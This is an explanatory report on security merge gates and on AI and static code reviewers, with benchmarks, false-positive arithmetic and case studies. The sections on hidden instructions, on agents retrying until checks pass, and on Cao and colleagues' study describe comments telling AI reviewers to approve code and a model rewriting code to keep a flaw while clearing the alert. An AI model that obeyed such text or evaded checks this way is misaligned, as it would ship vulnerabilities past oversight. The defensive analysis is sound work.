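To test AI reviewers, Chen and colleagues built MalPR-Bench, a set of 89 harmful and 50 harmless pull requests from 44 repositories. For each harmful one, they wrote down the vulnerability that a reviewer should find and the evidence needed to support it. A review of a harmful pull request gets four yes-or-no scores:

- **Verdict:** did it block the change?
- **Identification:** did it describe the intended vulnerability?
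- **Evidence:** did it also support that description with the right facts and places in the code?
- **Attributable block:** did it achieve all three?

They used 14 harmful cases to develop PRGuard, which leaves 75 for testing. Of these, 12 were vulnerabilities that PRGuard itself had discovered. The table gives results for the other 63 and for the harmless controls, with PRGuard running on two different language models:

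| Pull requests | Number | GPT-5.5 identified | GPT-5.5 blocked | DeepSeek v4-pro identified | DeepSeek v4-pro blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed protection visible in the diff | 37 | 37 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| Security fix with one protection left out | 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Other flaws from project histories | 19 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Harmless controls | 50 | – | 5 | – | 4 |

When the diff showed a protection being removed, both models identified the vulnerability every time. But GPT-5.5 failed to block 11 of those 37 changes, usually because the second check didn't fully establish the evidence. Flagging a change requires only the identification, so a team using PRGuard could send every suspected removal to a person, including those it only comments on. Chen and colleagues report blocks on the harmless controls but not comments, so their results don't show how many extra false positives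 this would cause.

Missing protections were much harder to find. Each model identified only three of the seven, and at least one of its four blocks was for the wrong reason. On 12 cases with a missing protection, a version of the reviewer that saw only the diff blocked one change with GPT-5.5, for an unrelated reason, and none with DeepSeek. The full system blocked six with GPT-5.5 and five with DeepSeek, but it also had extra checking stages, so better context may not explain the whole improvement.

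The 8–10% rate of false blocks on controls can't be assumed to apply to everyday work either, because each control is a complete security fix, which is an unusual kind of pull request. How many false blocks a team would have to deal with at such a rate also depends on how many changes it makes.

### CodeRabbit and CodeQL on the same cases

Chen and colleagues also ran CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, on 31 of the harmful pull requests. It blocked 24 but identified only 16 of the intended vulnerabilities, while PRGuard running on DeepSeek blocked 22 and identified 22. CodeRabbit missed all seven vulnerabilities for which the evidence was outside the files that the pull request changed.

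PRGuard's lead over CodeRabbit comes entirely from the 12 vulnerabilities that PRGuard had discovered itself. PRGuard identified ten of these when rerun with DeepSeek, and CodeRabbit identified four. On the remaining 19 cases, each tool identified 12, but CodeRabbit made 12 fully supported blocks and PRGuard made 9. The comparison is stronger evidence that reviewers struggle with distant code than that PRGuard is the better product.

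CodeQL's standard security queries applied to 21 of the 31 cases. They identified none of the intended vulnerabilities and produced one block, for an unrelated reason. This fits the earlier finding that stock rules rarely detect missing permission checks.

PRGuard shows that an AI reviewer can find real flaws of this kind. It blocked 19 of about 80 past changes that looked worth investigating, and the researchers confirmed 12 vulnerabilities with working attacks. One was very similar to the invoice problem. A shop's public endpoints accepted an order number without checking whose order it was, so an attacker could replace another customer's delivery address.

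### Real changes in SecPRBench

Most of the harmful changes in MalPR-Bench are modified security fixes, so the relevant code is unusually prominent in the diff. Yang and colleagues built SecPRBench from 265 real changes to nine large C, C++ and Rust projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL and Chrome's JavaScript engine. Nearly all of these changes are the original commits that introduced a vulnerability. Automatic checks supported the labels for 217 of them, mostly by running an attack that succeeded after the change but failed before it and after the repair, and people decided the labels for the other 48.

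Another language model judged whether each review explained the cause of the vulnerability. A comment on the right line with the wrong explanation counted as a miss.

| Model | Vulnerabilities found | Average cost per review | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 minutes |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 minutes |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | $4.99 | 20.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 minutes |
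| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | $0.83 | 5.5 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | $0.74 | 2.7 minutes |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | $0.02 | 2.7 minutes |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 minutes |

The top four models are too close to separate statistically, so cost and speed are better reasons for choosing between them. Models can improve quickly from one version to the next. GPT-6 sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. Grok, GPT-6 sol and GLM together found 90% of the vulnerabilities. Adding the other five models raised this to only 91%, and none of the eight found the remaining 23.

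A web team using Python will probably get different results, because many of the flaws in SecPRBench are memory errors that Python normally prevents. The models found 73.1% of memory errors on average, but 51.5% of logic errors, the group that best matches a missing ownership check. Average recall also fell from 69.6% for flaws involving one file to 38.5% for those involving five or more.

The instructions and tools around a model affect how readily it reports a problem. OpenAI's Codex Security tool lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the model more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code tool raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the cases it completed. However, it produced an average of 8.4 findings per change instead of 2.5, at about ten times the median cost.

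### A wrong diagnosis in the right file

In 68% of the misses in SecPRBench, the reviewer reported something in a file that contained the vulnerability but gave the wrong explanation. Such a report is a failure for automatic repair but may be enough for a flag. For example, suppose a reviewer wrongly warns that `get_invoice_pdf` allows an attack on the database. A security engineer who reads the function because of that warning may notice that it never checks the invoice's owner.

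If those misses count as successes, the average share of harmful changes caught rises from 63% to about 88%, assuming that the correct reports also named the right file. However, 92.3% of the non-empty reports on repaired versions also named a file where the original vulnerability had been. Counting the empty reports too, 75% of reviews of repaired versions would have raised the flag, so it does little to distinguish vulnerable changes from repaired ones.

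The main reason is that the diff already shows the reviewer the right files. In a pull request that changes one file, naming that file adds no information. The repaired versions may contain other flaws, and they change the same security-sensitive code, so some of the flags on them would be worth a person's time. But a path rule could have raised those flags with less computation.

A finding's explanation is more informative than its location. When a model's only finding on a vulnerable change was correct, the model reported nothing on the repaired version 44% of the time, compared with 16% when its only finding was wrong. A team could therefore require findings to explain plausibly which protection fails and for whom, without requiring every detail to be right.

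A wrong explanation can also lead people away from the flaw. CodeRabbit blocked the production pull request that let users reach another project's data, but because of an unrelated problem with displaying secrets. A developer could fix that problem, pass a second review and merge the code without adding the missing ownership check. The gate should keep the flag until a qualified person approves the change, even if the reported problem is fixed. That person should review all the protections in the flagged code, not just the one the AI reviewer mentioned.

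Neither benchmark measures how often a reviewer would flag an ordinary change, such as a new currency field. A team can estimate this by running the reviewer on a few hundred recent pull requests and having someone check the flags. RedFlag's evaluation mode supports this kind of test.

### Different answers from the same reviewer

A language model can give different answers to the same input, partly because it normally chooses its words with some randomness. Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard twice on 44 harmful pull requests. The decision to block changed between runs in 18% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 25% with DeepSeek. Identification changed less often, in 5% and 7% of cases, which is another reason to base a flag on the finding rather than the final verdict. Yang and colleagues ran each model once per change, so their table doesn't show this variation.

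Inconsistent reviews matter when coding agents keep trying until their checks pass. Suppose a reviewer misses a particular flaw in one run out of four. If the agent pushes five small commits and each gets an independent review, there is a 76% chance that at least one review misses the flaw. If the latest result replaces the earlier ones, the agent can merge the flaw without intending to cheat. Keeping every flag until a person clears it prevents this.

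Reviewing each change twice and flagging it if either review finds a problem would raise recall, but also cost and false positives. At the prices in SecPRBench, reviewing 300 pull requests a day once each would cost $132 a day with Opus 5.5 and about $1,500 with GLM 5.3. Reviewing every new commit would multiply these costs. PRGuard's reviews took a median of 79 to 167 seconds, depending on the model and the type of case.

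### Instructions hidden in a pull request

An AI reviewer reads text written by the person or agent whose work it is judging. If the description of a change says that middleware already checks who owns each invoice, the reviewer should verify that in the code. If a code comment tells AI reviewers to approve the file, the reviewer should ignore it. A language model won't do either reliably. Yang and colleagues cite work showing that the way a change is described can bias a model's security review.

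The team can limit the damage by restricting what the reviewer can do. PRGuard reads a fixed copy of the repository, never runs its code and doesn't let the pull request direct it to outside websites. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden instructions could still influence its judgment or use up its limited searches. RedFlag strips HTML comments by default, since they could hide instructions that GitHub doesn't display in a pull request's description. The reviewer's instructions, like the gate's rules, should come from the base branch.

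GitLab's reviewer also reads comments and linked issues, which are useful for understanding a feature but let people other than the author supply text. RedFlag can also filter commits by title. Skipping commits this way has the same weakness as other exemptions based on names that authors choose.

The safest arrangement is to let the AI reviewer add flags but never remove one raised by a path rule, static analysis or a before-and-after comparison. An attacker who fools the AI reviewer then suppresses only that reviewer's flags. If the AI reviewer can approve changes by itself, as part of RADAR does, an attacker who fools it could also avoid human review.

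## False alarms and the load on reviewers

Every flag takes a reviewer's time, whether or not the change is harmful. Most changes are harmless, so even a check that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alarms.

### Working out the precision

Three numbers determine precision:

- `p`, the share of all changes that are weakening changes;
- `r`, the recall;
- `f`, the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless changes that get a flag.

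Among all changes, a share `p × r` are weakening changes with a flag, and a share `(1 − p) × f` are harmless changes with a flag. So:

```text
precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)
```

Suppose a company has 1,000 pull requests a week and 1% of them weaken a protection. Its checks have a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 8%. Of the 10 weakening changes, the checks flag about 8 and miss about 2. Of the 990 harmless changes, they flag about 79. The security team therefore gets about 87 flags a week, and about 8 of them are correct, which is a precision of 9%.

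The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. Here the false-positive rate is 8%, meaning that the checks flag 8% of harmless changes, but 91% of the flags are wrong.

At 15 minutes a flag, the 87 reviews take about 22 hours a week, or a little under three hours for each flagged change that weakens security. Most companies would readily accept this workload to avoid leaking every customer's invoices. Keeping reviewers attentive is harder, because someone who has just cleared ten harmless changes has to read the eleventh as carefully as the first.

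Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change to the example | Flags a week | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 7.8 | 9% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 89 | 10 | 11% |
| False-positive rate falls to 1% | 18 | 7.8 | 44% |
| 5% of changes are weakening changes | 115 | 39 | 34% |
| 0.1% of changes are weakening changes | 81 | 0.8 | 1% |

Perfect recall barely improves precision. Flagging fewer harmless changes improves it a great deal.

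The two rates in the example come from Chen and colleagues, whose AI reviewer, running on DeepSeek, blocked 49 of 63 harmful pull requests and 4 of 50 harmless ones. Neither rate is a safe guide to ordinary work, because most of the harmful cases showed a protection being removed and all the harmless ones were security fixes. The researchers treat the combined total as descriptive only. Even for security fixes, 4 out of 50 is consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 19%, or between 22 and 190 false positives a week in the example.

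The 1% is an assumption. The finding that about 60% of WordPress and MediaWiki commits altered some protection can't replace it, because that figure includes commits that improved protection. A team has to measure all three numbers on its own changes.

### How rules add up

Teams tend to add a rule after each incident and seldom remove one. If `k` independent rules each flag a share `f` of harmless changes, a harmless change avoids all of them with probability `(1 − f)^k`. The share that gets at least one flag is therefore `1 − (1 − f)^k`.

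| Number of rules, each flagging 1% of harmless changes | Harmless changes flagged | False positives a week, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 95 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 180 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 391 |

Real rules aren't independent. If they often fire on the same change, the total is lower than the formula gives. For example, an edit to the invoice endpoint may set off a path rule, a deleted-lines rule and an AI reviewer at once. If the rules mostly fire on different changes, the total is higher, up to `k × f`.

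By the same formula, keeping the overall false-positive rate at 8% with 20 independent rules means each rule can flag only about 0.4% of harmless changes, or four a week. A rule that flags ten harmless changes a week seems to raise few false alarms when tested alone, but that is more than twice the limit.

### Wrong flags and harmless changes to sensitive code

Reviewers dislike flags on code that has no security role and flags on security code that was changed correctly. For example, a rule that looks for deleted ownership checks might flag a pull request that removes `owner_id` from a sample-data script. The tool is wrong in this case because the script never protected anything. The rule might also flag a pull request that correctly moves the real ownership check from the invoice endpoint into `load_invoice_for`. That flag is also a false positive, since the change weakens no protection,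 but a careful team would probably still want someone to look at it because a small mistake could expose every invoice.

How a team defines a correct flag can change its results more than a better tool would. Suppose 50 of the 79 false positives in the example were harmless changes to real protections. Precision is 9% if only changes that weaken a protection count as correct flags, but 66% if every change that deserved a look counts. Published rates for two tools are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same definition.

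Google used another definition. In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018), a finding is an "effective false positive" if developers took no positive action after seeing it. A correct warning therefore counts as a false positive if nobody understands it, while a mistaken warning is not counted if it leads someone to tidy the code. In one case, developers complained roughly once a week that a check on text formatting was wrong, although it was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to explain the problem directly.

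This definition works well for advice but badly for a mandatory review. Suppose a security reviewer reads the accountant feature, confirms that the company wants it and approves it unchanged. Google's measure would count the flag as a failure because nobody edited any code in response, even though the right person reviewed a deliberate weakening because of it. A merge gate could instead have the reviewer choose one of four outcomes when clearing a flag: nothing sensitive, sensitive but harmless, an intended weakening, or an unintended one. The team can then calculate precision under whichever definition it needs.

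### What Google and Facebook learned

The best-known accounts of these tools at scale date from 2018 and 2019, before coding agents. They are still useful because they describe how people reacted to the same findings delivered in different ways.

Google tried three times to get its developers to use FindBugs, a program that looks for common mistakes in Java. In 2006 it put the results on a dashboard, which few people visited. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Many of the rest were real bugs that weren't important enough to fix. Google then posted the warnings as comments during code review, but stopped in 2011, partly because false positives had made users distrust the tool.

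By 2018 Google had set stricter limits on false alarms for checks that interrupted people more. A check that stopped the program from building had to produce no effective false positives, while one that only commented during code review could have up to 10%. Each comment had a "Please fix" button and a "Not useful" button, and the team disabled an analyser when its "Not useful" clicks exceeded 10% of its "Please fix" clicks. Across all analysers, developers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day and "Please fix" more than 5,000 times. People who ignored a comment may have clicked neither, so the clicks probably understate the annoyance. Sadowski and colleagues admit that one of them chose the 10% limit somewhat arbitrarily, though it seemed to suit developers.

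Few checks for weakening changes could meet that limit if only real weakenings counted as correct flags. If 1% of changes weaken a protection and a check catches 78% of them, 90% precision requires a false-positive rate below 0.09%. With 990 harmless changes a week, that is less than one false positive a week.

Facebook's experience suggests that timing matters too. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes Infer, an analyser that looks for crashes and other errors. At first Infer ran every night on the whole Android code base, and its team assigned 20 to 30 of the issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. Developers fixed almost none of them, even though the team believed fewer than 20% were false positives. Facebook then had Infer comment on each change during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of what it reported. The developers said they already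 had the code in mind during a review, and that a comment on their own change was likely to be relevant to them.

The comparison is not quite like for like, because the nightly run reported problems in code already in use, where the worst bugs had often come to light in other ways, while the review comments covered only new problems. Google's surveys showed the same effect. Developers considered 74% of the issues caught during a build to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in merged code. Facebook's jump from near zero to 70% may therefore reflect better findings as well as better timing. Either way, a merge gate has the advantage because it acts while the author is still working on the change.

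For security, Facebook accepted more false positives than it did for other bugs, but it didn't show them to everybody. Its security analyser, Zoncolan, sent each finding to one of three places:

- If a category of finding was very reliable, Zoncolan commented directly on the change.
- If a finding needed an expert's judgment, it went to the security engineer on call, who could block the change.
- Everything else went on a list that security engineers searched during their own reviews.

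Only about a third of the categories were reliable enough for Zoncolan to report them on individual changes. These categories still accounted for 211 severe issues over six months, compared with 122 from the full list. People acted on about 80% of Zoncolan's reports. Google's strict limit and Facebook's looser one can both be sensible, because a specialist whose job is to judge doubtful cases will tolerate more of them than a developer trying to finish a feature.

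### False positives since then

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) describes much the same problem in warnings from the analysers that the Chinese technology company Tencent uses in code review. In the final dataset, 328 warnings were false and 105 were real bugs, a false share of 76%. The share was above 90% when the researchers counted the records they had to discard for lack of context. They attribute this to the company's deliberate choice to favour recall so that its tools don't overlook bugs. The study covered bugs in general rather than weakened protections, but a precision below 10% is close to that of the invented example.

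*On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026), a review of research on security analysers, found that more than two-thirds of the papers mentioned false positives as a problem for developers, nearly twice as many as mentioned poor output, the next most common complaint. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) cites an earlier survey in which Microsoft's developers said they would accept some missed defects in return for far fewer false positives. But missed defects can also harm people other than the developers, so a security team shouldn't decide this trade-off on developers' preferences alone.

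Reviewers also seem to be paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code review in the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI, covering between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. Human comments per thousand changed lines fell for every type of pull request, and the rate for changes with no trace of AI fell to about the rate for AI-written ones. Fatigue could explain this, but the rate would also fall if pull requests grew longer, or if AI reviewers made the comments that people used to make.

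### Whether reviewers catch what the checks flag

A correct flag prevents nothing if the reviewer approves the change without noticing the problem. The share of security-weakening changes that a gate stops is its recall multiplied by the share of flagged weakenings that reviewers recognise. In the example, the gate correctly flags about 8 of the 10 weakening changes each week. Reviewers stop about 7 if they recognise 90% of those flagged, and about 4 if they recognise half.

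A less sensitive check can stop more harmful changes if it gives reviewers more time for each flag. Suppose a team tightens its rules so that recall falls from 78% to 70% and the false-positive rate falls from 8% to 2%. Weekly flags drop from 87 to 27. If reviewers use the extra time to recognise 70% of the flagged harmful changes instead of half, they stop 4.9 a week instead of 3.9. Nobody has measured how much reviewers improve when they have fewer flags, so a team would have to test this for itself.

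The most detailed evidence on what reviewers miss comes from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system for laptops. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared 516 reviews in which somebody caught a security defect with 374 in which reviewers approved code containing one. They found the first group by searching review comments for 105 security terms and checking the results by hand. They found the second by tracing security bugs that the project had later fixed back to the changes that introduced them.

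| Type of defect | Caught | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 | 0% |
| Race condition (an error in the timing of parallel tasks) | 73 | 10 | 12% |
| Improper access control | 8 | 58 | 88% |
| Improper input validation | 9 | 72 | 89% |
| Insufficient check that data is authentic | 0 | 13 | 100% |

This was a case-control study, which selects examples by their outcome, so the overall balance depended on how the researchers collected the two groups. The percentages therefore aren't the rates at which reviewers miss defects in everyday work. The differences between types of defect are more trustworthy. Reviewers could recognise a dangerous function from a few lines of code, but they had to understand much more of the program to notice a missing permission check. Static analysis and AI reviewers have the same weakness, so automated checks and human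 reviewers may miss the same changes.

Paul and colleagues also looked for features of a review that went with catching the defect. Several bear on how to design a gate:

- Reviewers caught fewer defects when a change touched more directories. This was the strongest predictor.
- They caught more when the review took longer, and when the reviewer had done a larger share of the earlier reviews of that file.
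- The odds of a catch were 4.55 times as high when the change was a bug fix.
- Reviewers who had done more reviews overall caught fewer defects.
- The number of reviewers made no significant difference.

The fourth result is surprising. The researchers suggest that people with many reviews may become tired or hurried, or that finding security defects takes a skill that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. The data can't show which explanation is right, but all three are reasons not to send every flag to the same busy person. The last result suggests that requiring a second approval won't help much if the second reviewer knows no more about security than the first.

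These were ordinary reviews, and nothing told the reviewer to look for a security problem. Reviewers might do much better with a flag that names the protection at risk. The bug-fix result is weak evidence for this, because reviewers may read a change more carefully when they already expect trouble. The researchers propose a "security critical" label for that reason, but they didn't test one.

### How reviewers treat agents' security changes

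Two 2026 studies of coding agents' pull requests give more recent figures, although they cover changes meant to improve security. Siddiq and colleagues found that maintainers merged 61.5% of the agents' security pull requests and 77.3% of their other pull requests. The median time to close was 3.9 hours for security pull requests and about seven minutes for the rest.

It would be easy to conclude that maintainers are much stricter about security, but most of the difference in merge rates comes from size. The researchers divided the pull requests into three groups by the length of their descriptions:

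| Length of description | Security changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |

Security changes took meaningfully longer to close than other changes only in the group with the longest descriptions, which contains three-quarters of the security changes. In that group, the median was 16.5 hours for security changes and 5.7 hours for the others. In the same repositories, 79.2% of human authors' security pull requests were merged, with a median time of 7 hours. A company that adds a mandatory security review should therefore expect its largest changes to wait longest.

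A slow review or a rejection doesn't show that anyone found a security problem. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues ran Semgrep on 675 security-related pull requests by agents, before and after each change, and found that 104 (15.4%) introduced at least one new finding. Their per-agent results add up to 51 of 354 merged pull requests with a new finding (14%) and 29 of 219 rejected ones (13%). Maintainers' decisions seem almost unrelated to what Semgrep detected. However, the maintainers may never have seen its results, and over a third of the findings concerned slow regular expressions, which many projects wouldn't treat as urgent.

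Maintainers gave no reason for 38.8% of the rejections, and another 12.3% of the rejected pull requests closed through inactivity. New bugs or broken interfaces explained 10.5%. A security team that judges its gate by the number of rejected changes will count many that lapsed for unrelated reasons, so it should record why each flagged change was held or refused.

### Trying out and retiring rules

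Trying out a new rule as a warning takes little of developers' time, but changes that weaken security can still merge during the trial, even when the rule catches them. Running the rule on the last three months of merged pull requests gives results sooner. A short live trial is still worthwhile, because the old changes may not resemble the ones written by the agents a team uses now.

Small trials can mislead. If a rule's flags are right 9% of the time, there is a 15% chance that its first 20 flags will all be wrong. A team that drops every rule with 20 wrong flags in a row at the start will lose some good ones.

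Once a rule is in use, the team needs results for that rule and not just for the whole system. Google gives the same advice about its analysers, on the grounds that problems nobody measures can't be fixed. Suppose the invoice team records these outcomes over three months:

| Rule | Flags | Weakening changes | Weakening changes that no other rule flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership check removed | 40 | 14 | 6 |
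| Any change in `billing/` | 300 | 9 | 1 |
| Line with `audit_log.write` deleted | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Session settings changed | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The `billing/` rule and the audit rule both have a precision of about 3%, but they should be treated differently. Retiring the `billing/` rule would remove up to 300 flags but miss one weakening change. Retiring the audit rule would remove far fewer flags and leave logging with no protection, so repairing it is better. Most of its false positives might come from developers who split a long logging call over two lines, and the analyser can detect that the call is still there. The session rule has caught nothing, but it raises only five flags a quarter and covers a mistake that would be serious.

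Narrowing the `billing/` rule to `billing/invoices.py` is a compromise between keeping the rule and retiring it. The team would stop seeing changes to invoice layouts, but would also miss new files, such as one containing the PDF endpoint. An ignore list, the usual remedy in research on security analysers, would hide less because it silences one finding at a time, but later changes can make an ignored finding dangerous.

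### Fewer interruptions for the same changes

If four rules flag one pull request, the security team should get one request with four reasons. Grouping saves the reviewer from opening the same diff four times, though it doesn't reduce the number of changes to review. The reviewer may, however, examine only the most obvious reason and clear the rest with it. Requiring a separate answer for each protection at risk, rather than for each finding, makes this harder and keeps the review form short.

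Teams can also group similar pull requests, for instance when an agent makes the same edit to 40 endpoints. A reviewer who reads three and approves all 40 is trusting that the other 37 match, so a program should first check that they do and show the reviewer any that differ.

Splitting large changes should also help, because the number of directories a change touched strongly predicted missed defects in Chromium OS. But splitting creates more pull requests, and two pull requests that are harmless on their own can combine to remove a protection.

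Facebook's method of sending doubtful findings only to specialists spares most developers from false positives, but it concentrates the work on a few people. At 15 minutes a flag, the 87 weekly flags in the example would take more than half of one engineer's week, so the team would have to rotate the duty or hire.

### Estimating what the checks miss

All these remedies reduce the number of flags, but each can also lower recall unnoticed, because a team sees every false positive but sees a missed change only if something goes wrong later. Facebook counted misses by comparing Zoncolan's findings with reports from outside researchers, manual security reviews and serious incidents, and by 2019 it knew of about 11 misses. This count includes only vulnerabilities that somebody discovered and that Zoncolan was supposed to detect, so it doesn't measure recall.

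Reading a random sample of unflagged changes is more direct, but misses are so rare that a small sample provides little information. In the example, 913 pull requests a week get no flag and about 2 of them are weakening changes, so someone who reads 50 of the 913 has only an 11% chance of finding one. If all 50 are clean, the upper limit on the miss rate is still about 6%, which would mean 55 missed changes a week and a recall of only 12%. To rule out a recall below 50%, someone would have to read about 350 unflagged changes without finding a miss.

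The team can get more from the same effort by sampling unevenly. Suppose 100 of the 913 unflagged changes add or edit an endpoint, and the reviewer reads 40 of those and 10 of the others. If 2 of the 40 are weakening changes, the estimate for all 100 is 5 (2 × 100/40). But a sample of 10 gives almost no information about the other 813 changes, where the misses may be of a kind that nobody has thought of.

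Any such estimate also assumes that the person reading the sample recognises a weakened protection, which the Chromium OS results give reason to doubt. To check, the team can take past security fixes, reverse them on a branch that can't merge, and mix the resulting diffs into the sample. Reviewers should know that this happens occasionally. If they recognise six out of ten planted changes, the real number of misses is probably well above the number they find. That recognition rate also gives a rough idea of how many correctly flagged changes they approve by mistake.

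## Changes written in a form the rules do not recognise

Some of the misses found in an audit are changes of a kind the rules cover, written in a form the rule writers didn't foresee. Deleted-line rules, static analysers and AI reviewers all work from how the code is written, but a protection depends on what the code does when it runs. An unfamiliar form can therefore cause a false positive as easily as a miss.

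### Three changes to the invoice application

An equivalent rewrite is a different way of writing code that behaves the same. Here a developer gives the ownership comparison a name:

```diff
-    if invoice.owner_id != user.id:
+    is_owner = invoice.owner_id == user.id
+    if not is_owner:
         abort(403)
```

The endpoint responds to every request as it did before, but the rule that matches deleted lines containing `owner_id` still flags the pull request, so a reviewer has to confirm that the behaviour has not changed.

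A change can also weaken security in a form that no rule matches. Suppose the script that imports customers starts giving everyone at a company the same user ID. The invoice endpoint is unchanged and still checks ownership on every request, but a warehouse worker can now read invoices that only the finance manager could read before. The team has rules for the endpoint, the login code and the permission settings, but none for the import script.

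The hardest changes to judge look equivalent to the code they replace but behave differently in a rare case. Suppose 10 of the company's 10,000 invoices came from an older system and have no recorded owner. The existing check denies everyone access to them, because no caller's ID equals a missing value. To stop the resulting errors, a developer rewrites the check to compare IDs only when an invoice has an owner. Both versions give the same results for 9,990 invoices, but anyone with a login can now read the other 10. The deleted-lines rule flags this change, but a reviewer who has already cleared a dozen harmless rewrites of the same line may assume this one is harmless too.

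### Refactoring, trial and error, and intent

Many of these changes come from refactoring, restructuring code without changing what it does. Even the refactoring commands built into code editors sometimes fail at this. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, collected 226 bugs from the refactoring tools of three Java editors. In 185 cases the new program didn't compile, which any build would catch, but in the other 41 it compiled and behaved differently. One tool moved a value out of the `if` that guarded it, so the program fetched the value whether or not the condition held. Experienced developers couldn't understand the problem from the first bug report.

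Language models make the same kind of mistake. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) tested six models that were told to simplify or speed up short Python programs, and to return a program unchanged if they couldn't edit it safely. Depending on the model, between 19% and 35% of the rewrites changed the program's behaviour. Of the 933 rewrites that did, 202 (about 22%) still passed all the existing tests. GPT-4o was the best of the six models, so current models probably break fewer programs. The share of broken programs that pass the tests also depends on the tests, so it may not have improved as much.

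An agent told to clear an alert can work by trial and error, editing the code and rescanning it until the alert disappears. The final version may fix the flaw or may just be code that the analyser can no longer follow, and the scan result is the same either way. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, point out that GitHub judges suggestions from its repair assistant, Copilot Autofix, in much the same way. A suggestion succeeds if the alert is gone, no new one has appeared and the tests still pass, which doesn't establish that the flaw is gone.

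Someone can also deliberately write a change in a form the rules don't recognise. A diff doesn't show its author's motive, so a team needs the same defences against an attacker, a hurried developer and a persistent agent.

### Rice's theorem

Improving the rules cannot remove the problem completely. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, states that no program can decide a non-trivial behavioural property correctly for all programs. A behavioural property, such as never sending an invoice to a stranger, depends only on what a program does. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

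The invoice example shows why. Suppose a perfect checker for leaked invoices existed. Take any program P that has no access to invoices, and build a new program from it:

```text
run P
then send invoice 1001 to anyone who asks
```

The new program leaks the invoice if and only if P eventually finishes. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no program can work this out for every P, so the perfect checker can't exist.

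A checker that gives every program a yes-or-no result must either miss some leaks or flag some safe code. If it can also return "unknown", a cautious gate has to flag those programs, and some of them will be safe. No tool can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave the same, so none can recognise every equivalent rewrite.

The theorem doesn't determine how often a checker will be wrong, and one could be right about every pull request a company ever receives. The theorem also doesn't cover questions about a program's text. A tool can always decide whether a function contains a call to `require_owner`, but this doesn't settle whether the function is safe.

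The theorem does not apply to restricted policy languages, because it assumes a language that can express any computation, including loops that never end. Cedar has no general loops, so a solver can determine whether two Cedar policies allow the same requests, even if they are written differently. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system that relies on this when a language model writes the policy. Before the model starts, the system calculates the intended result from material that people have reviewed and fixes it as the target.

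Some guarantees are also possible for general code if they cover only a defined class of rewrites. *A Categorical Basis for Robust Program Analysis* (2026) proves that certain analyses of numerical programs give matching results after a linear change of variables, such as counting in cents instead of euros. Earlier researchers had observed that numerical analyses often lack this property.

### Rewrites that change an analyser's verdict

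Researchers measure the problem with metamorphic testing. They rewrite a program without changing its behaviour, run the tool on both versions, and count a changed verdict as an error.

Cao and colleagues took 172 data flows that CodeQL had correctly reported in real, vulnerable JavaScript packages. For each, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the alert and had it rewrite one function, three separate times, as a plausible piece of maintenance. They then ran CodeQL again. One researcher checked every rewrite by hand, and another rechecked every case where the alert had disappeared. In a control run, the same model refactored the same functions without knowing about the alert.

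| | With the alert | Without the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites that made the alert disappear | 70 of 514 (13.6%) | 0 of 516 |
| Flows whose alert disappeared in at least one of three rewrites | 26.2% | 0% |
| Median number of lines changed | 3 | 14 |

The control result is reassuring about ordinary refactoring, because CodeQL still raised its alert after much larger edits that weren't meant to evade it. However, the three control attempts on each function were usually alike, so they amount to fewer than 516 independent trials.

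The 26.2% figure comes from tests in which the researchers explicitly told the model to keep the flaw and make the alert disappear, though they present it as the risk in any workflow that stops at a clean scan. An agent trying to repair the code will often succeed, and the study doesn't measure how often such an agent stops at a false repair instead. The flaws were also mostly unsafe file paths and system commands, not missing permission checks.

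Adding more analysers caught only some of the rewrites that CodeQL missed. Of the missed rewrites, 43 involved flaws that ODGen, a separately built data-flow analyser, had originally detected, and ODGen missed 32 of them. Of the 30 that were also within the scope of a third tool, njsscan, all three tools missed 16. A newer CodeQL release missed all 70 of the original rewrites.

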